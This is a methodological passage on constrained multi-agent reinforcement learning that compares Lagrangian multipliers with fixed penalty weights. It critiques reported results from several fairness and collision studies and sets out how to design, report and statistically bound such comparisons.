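Ekpo and colleagues conclude that the dual steps reliably enforce the constraint, whereas fixed penalties cannot guarantee any level of fairness. At first sight the case is strong. The index rises to 0.93, and even at that threshold the team succeeds slightly more often than the team with no penalty. The gain in fairness is statistically significant at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, though not at the other two. (The reported p-values of 0.001 and 0.002 are too small for a rank test of five runs against five, so the researchers must have pooled runs with different fixed weights.)

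### Problems with the AdaFair results

At a threshold of 0.85, the multiplier ended at its cap of 20 in every run, so the fairest team in the study finished training with what was effectively a fixed weight of 20. This is halfway between the two fixed weights that gave indices of 0.43 and 0.47. If the methods differed only in the dual step, one would expect an index of about 0.45, but the team's index was 0.93.

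The same doubt applies to the other thresholds. Average final multipliers of 3.6 to 7.4 went with indices of 0.60 to 0.67, while a fixed weight of 30 gave only 0.47. The most likely explanation is that the fixed-weight teams had a different penalty, or the same one on a different scale. The multiplier λ may also have been higher earlier in training, so that the agents learned to share work before it fell.

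Ekpo and colleagues argue that the choice of fixed weights does not affect their main claim, since no fixed weight comes with a guarantee. That is a fair point about guarantees, but it doesn't show that the dual steps caused the higher index. Retraining the constrained version with λ frozen at 5.6 and at 20 would be a much better test.

The satisfaction rates also conflict with the indices. If 99% of episodes reach an index of 0.75, the average must be at least 0.74, but the table gives 0.67. At a threshold of 0.65, the average of 0.64 is slightly too low for a rate of 100%. At 0.55, the average is possible but the standard deviation of 0.28 is not, because numbers between 0.55 and 1 that average 0.60 have a standard deviation of at most about 0.15. The two columns probably describe different episodes or calculations. The result without a penalty also looks odd. Jain's index for three agents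 cannot be lower than 1/3, so an average of 0.33 is incompatible with a standard deviation of 0.10, unless the code gives a score of 0 to episodes in which nobody completes a task.

It is also unclear why the multiplier stayed at its cap if 99% of episodes met the threshold, since dual steps should then have lowered it. This may be because training and testing use different constraints. The training constraint covers the index at every step of the episode, with more weight on early steps, whereas the reported index uses only the workloads at the end. The index is 1/3 when the first agent completes a task, 2/3 when a second agent has done the same amount of work, and 1 only when the third has too. Even a team that shares its work perfectly is therefore below 0.85 for part of every episode, and possibly no policy satisfies the training constraint.

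Ekpo and colleagues leave the satisfaction column blank for fixed weights because, they explain, these methods have no mechanism to enforce a threshold, although the share of episodes that end above 0.85 can be counted for any team, however it was trained. With an average index of 0.47, that share is at most 55%. The constrained team at 0.85 therefore probably divided its work more evenly than the fixed-weight teams, but the study gives little reason to credit the multiplier for this.

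### A graded penalty in data harvesting

How a cost grades failure can matter far more than whether its weight adapts. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting*, simulated three flying agents that collect data from sensors on the ground and then go to set destinations. One central controller steers all three and loses 1 point per step, so it should finish quickly. The researchers compared three ways of treating a mission that ends unfinished:

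- A "Lagrangian penalty" charges for the time the agents would still need to reach their destinations and for each unit of data left behind.
- A large terminal penalty charges every unfinished mission the same amount.
- The third version has no penalty at the end.

Each version ran 30 times, with ten random seeds for each of three sets of training settings. Missions took 18.1 steps on average with the Lagrangian penalty, 105.8 with the large terminal penalty and 27.8 with no penalty. Unfinished missions counted as the maximum length.

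Wu and colleagues choose the weights in advance, large enough that every failed mission scores worse than a successful one, and describe no dual step, so despite the name this is not evidence for multipliers. The best and worst results in the study both come from fixed penalties. Under the large terminal penalty, a mission that leaves one unit of data behind scores as badly as one that collects nothing, so the controller gets no signal that it is getting closer to success. Under the graded penalty, every extra unit collected improves the score.

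The graded version is a violation penalty, since it is zero once the agents have done everything required. As is usual with such penalties, any sufficiently large weight leads to the same best policy. A researcher who compared a multiplier on the graded version with a fixed weight on the all-or-nothing version would find a huge difference and might wrongly attribute it to the multiplier.

### Choosing the weight after training

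*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests a method that postpones the choice of weight. Between three and ten agents have to spread out over an equal number of landmarks without colliding. For every pair of agents, a shared network makes two separate predictions, one of how much the pair's actions will help to cover landmarks and one of how often the two will collide. When the agents act, they look for the combination of actions with the highest total of

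coverage value + λ × collision value

where the collision value is negative. They find it, at least approximately, by passing messages about what each action is worth to each pair.

A dual step adjusts λ during training, but afterwards the experimenter sets it by hand, so the same trained team can act at λ = 0, λ = 10 or any value in between. The five comparison methods each need a new training run for every setting. Four of them (IQL, QMIX, DCG and MAPPO) mix a collision penalty into the reward at a fixed ratio of 0, 0.3 or 0.6. The fifth is MAPPO-Lagrangian. The table shows some of the results for ten agents, averaged over two seeds.

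| Team of ten | Colliding pairs per step | Landmarks covered |
|---|---|---|
| New method, λ = 0 | 0.122 | 27.1% |
| New method, λ = 0.5 | 0.082 | 24.7% |
| New method, λ = 1 | 0.053 | 21.8% |
| New method, λ = 2 | 0.034 | 12.2% |
| New method, λ = 5 | 0.020 | 1.9% |
| DCG, ratio 0 | 0.227 | 22.4% |
| MAPPO, ratio 0.6 | 0.039 | 17.4% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 0.025 | 12.6% |

The paper claims that the new method dominates every rival at every team size, meaning that some value of λ does at least as well on both measures. This is not true for ten agents. MAPPO with a fixed ratio of 0.6 had fewer collisions than the new method at λ = 1 and covered more landmarks than it did at λ = 2. MAPPO-Lagrangian did better than λ = 2 on both measures, although its coverage varied enormously between the two seeds. (The text also mentions coverage of 70–82% for three agents, but the highest figure in the tables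 is 47.6%.)

With smaller teams, the new method is usually far ahead, but the multiplier is not the main reason. With λ = 0, agents give no weight to predicted collisions when they act, yet the new method still covered more landmarks than any rival at every team size. At that setting, three agents covered 47.6% of landmarks, while the best rival covered 24.2% and had about six times as many collisions. The lead probably comes from the message passing and from a reward that reflects how much the members of each pair contribute.

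The study's comparison of MAPPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian comes closer to testing constraints against penalties, because the two share a learning algorithm. Each cell below gives the coverage and then the number of colliding pairs per step, for the highest fixed ratio and the loosest cost limit that the researchers tried.

| Agents | MAPPO, ratio 0.6 | MAPPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.9%, 0.008 | 10.0%, 0.007 |
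| 4 | 9.9%, 0.017 | 11.2%, 0.014 |
| 6 | 7.2%, 0.018 | 7.4%, 0.031 |
| 10 | 17.4%, 0.039 | 12.6%, 0.025 |

With four agents, the multiplier was better on both measures. With six, it had many more collisions and almost the same coverage. In the other two cases, each method was better on one measure. These results show no consistent advantage for either method, though two seeds are too few for a firm conclusion.

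The more useful lesson may be that trying a new weight here requires only new test episodes. The argument that a fixed weight takes many training runs to find assumes that each new weight requires retraining. A designer with six agents might accept at most 0.03 colliding pairs per step. Testing the trained team at nine values of λ shows that λ = 0.5 just meets this limit, with 0.0299 collisions and 33.2% coverage. The designer sets a threshold, as with a constraint, and then meets it with a fixed weight.

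The shortcut makes the collision prediction less accurate because it assumes that the agents will ignore collisions from the next step onwards, which is false whenever λ is above zero. The paper describes a version that avoids this error by training the network on many values of λ, but leaves testing it to future work. Large values of λ also worked badly. At λ = 10, three agents covered only 1.3% of landmarks and collided slightly more often than at λ = 5.

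### Fair-PPO

Fixed penalties look better when researchers try many of them. In La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, the penalty concerns the gap between two groups, one of which has a disadvantage such as moving more slowly. The method, Fair-PPO, subtracts

α × (gap in past rewards) + β × (gap in predicted future rewards)

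from the objective of PPO, a standard learning algorithm. The second term lets agents respond to a gap before it has fully opened up. The researchers tried five values from 0 to 1 for each weight, which makes 25 combinations, including ordinary PPO with both weights at 0.

One of the two games used to test Fair-PPO is a version of Allelopathic Harvest in which agents plant, ripen and eat berries of two colours, and half of the agents can move only every second turn. Several weight combinations reduced the gap between fast and slow agents, but they generally also lowered total reward. Under the fairest policies, agents spent much of their time ripening bushes, which helps others, and less time eating. Fair-PPO did about as well as SOTO on the trade-off between fairness and reward. FEN had the smallest gap, but its agents ate the berries until the supply ran out, so their rewards were low.

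The second game is a simulated hospital with 300 patients a day, some of whom need help to move around. One agent assigns escorts, another sends patients to wards and a third moves doctors between wards. The gap is the difference in rewards between patients with and without impaired mobility.

| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 105.9 | 6.83 |
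| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.25 | 105.7 | 6.98 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.5 | 105.8 | 6.62 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 | 68.7 | 5.31 |
| FEN | 223.2 | 11.76 |
| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.10 |

The effect of a given penalty weight is hard to predict. Compared with PPO, one of the three penalised versions had a slightly larger gap, another had a slightly smaller one, and the third had a 22% smaller gap but treated 35% fewer patients. SOTO treated 3.5 times as many patients as the third version. An absolute gap tends to shrink when everybody gets less, so comparing methods by this gap may partly favour those that treat fewer patients.

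The penalty's effect on the number of patients treated is also uncertain. In a second table, which breaks down the gap by the patients' priority, ordinary PPO treats only 63.9 patients a day instead of 105.9. If the same method's results can vary this much between evaluations, the fall to 68.7 may have little to do with the penalty.

La Malfa and colleagues did not include a method with a multiplier, so their results don't show whether constraints or penalties work better. They do show that a fixed penalty can compete with specialised fairness methods in at least one game, after a search over two dozen settings. The AdaFair study tried only two nonzero weights for its fixed penalty, so it probably underestimates how well a fixed penalty can perform. The clearest result in favour of a fixed weight is still Palit and colleagues' lending simulation, although that weight came from earlier runs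 with multipliers.

### Designing a fair comparison

A fair test uses the same learning algorithm and cost function throughout. The researcher trains one group of agents with dual steps and another with the dual steps switched off. A third group should have a violation penalty, which uses the same threshold as the constraint but needs no multiplier. If the multiplier settles at some value, the researcher can also train a fourth group with the weight fixed at that value from the start. If this group behaves like the one trained with dual steps, the multiplier helped by finding the weight. If it does worse, how the multiplier changed during training probably mattered too.

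Each method should get the same amount of tuning, measured in environment steps and including failed runs. With 20 training runs per method, the researcher could test the fixed penalty with a wide range of weights and then with values near the best one. The multiplier's runs could be used to tune its step size, starting value and cap. Reporting each method's best result after one, five and 20 runs would test the claim that multipliers need less tuning. If multipliers do better after one run but the methods do equally well after 20, multipliers save computation but don't lead to better policies.

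Researchers should choose the settings on one set of episodes, retrain the chosen versions with new random seeds, and report results from episodes not used to choose the settings. Otherwise the method with more settings to choose from has an unfair advantage.

Comparing only reward or only cost can make either form look better. A policy trained with a low fixed penalty weight can earn more reward than the constrained policy by breaking the limit, and one trained with a high weight can reduce the cost further by giving up reward. Experiments should compare the rewards of policies that meet the same threshold, or whole curves of reward against cost. For the fishing fleet, the two forms give the same curve. The curves may differ in a problem with a duality gap or ties between policies, and that difference would be evidence for one form over the other.

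### Reporting violations

An average cost doesn't show which episodes and agents produced it. A useful report gives the share of episodes that break the limit, the typical and largest excess, and the same figures for each agent. Suppose ten agents should each get some minimum income. The average shortfall rate is 5% if every agent falls short in 5% of episodes, but also if one agent falls short in half of all episodes and the others never do. The researcher should calculate these figures the same way for all methods, including those trained without a threshold.

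Costs that grow with team size need rescaling. In the landmark task at λ = 1, the number of colliding pairs per step rose almost sixteenfold, from 0.0034 with three agents to 0.0534 with ten. But ten agents form 45 pairs and three agents form only three, so the rate per pair hardly changed, as *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* points out.

A plot of each multiplier throughout training is easy to include and shows whether the multiplier settled, kept oscillating, or stayed at zero or at its cap. The average of the final values over several runs is much less informative. For example, AdaFair's final multiplier averaged 7.4 ± 7.6 at a threshold of 0.75, which suggests that it was close to zero in some runs and high in others.

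### Testing under new conditions

Two different tests can give opposite impressions of these approaches. One puts the trained agents, unchanged, into new conditions. Most multiplier methods produce an ordinary policy that has no dual step after training, so there is no general reason to expect it to adapt better than a policy trained with a fixed penalty. The exceptions are methods that keep updating the multipliers after training, such as state augmentation.

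The other test is to retrain the agents in the new conditions with the old penalty weight or the old constraint threshold. The two approaches should differ in this test. When the price of fish doubled, for example, only the old threshold still kept the fleet within its limit. A study that reports only the first test would miss this advantage of constraints.

The new conditions should include some that are likely to increase violations. The coordination-graph study trained agents on random arrangements of landmarks and also tested them on fixed ones, such as a straight line or two clusters. For ten agents, the scale on the plots for the fixed arrangements runs up to 3.5 colliding pairs per step, compared with about 0.2 for random arrangements. A low violation rate under familiar conditions may be a poor predictor of the rate in such cases.

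### How many clean episodes are enough

Suppose a team completes n test episodes without a violation. If its true violation rate is p and the episodes are independent, the probability of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. Rates for which this probability is below 5% are implausible, so the highest plausible rate solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If n episodes contain no violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate p is close to 3/n for small p, which statisticians call the "rule of three". A hundred episodes without a violation therefore support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below about 3%.

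| Claimed violation rate | Clean episodes needed |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single violation raises the upper bound on the violation rate to about 4.7/n, so researchers who see one violation in 299 episodes can claim only that the rate is below about 1.6%. They have to fix the number of episodes in advance, because testing until the record looks good enough invalidates the calculation.

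The bound applies to one trained team under the conditions of the test. It does not measure how often the training method produces a compliant team, because even thousands of episodes with the same policy come from a single training run. A designer would have to estimate that rate by counting training runs. If five runs out of five produce a compliant team, the method could still plausibly fail in up to 45% of runs. Bringing this figure below 5% would take 59 runs without a failure.
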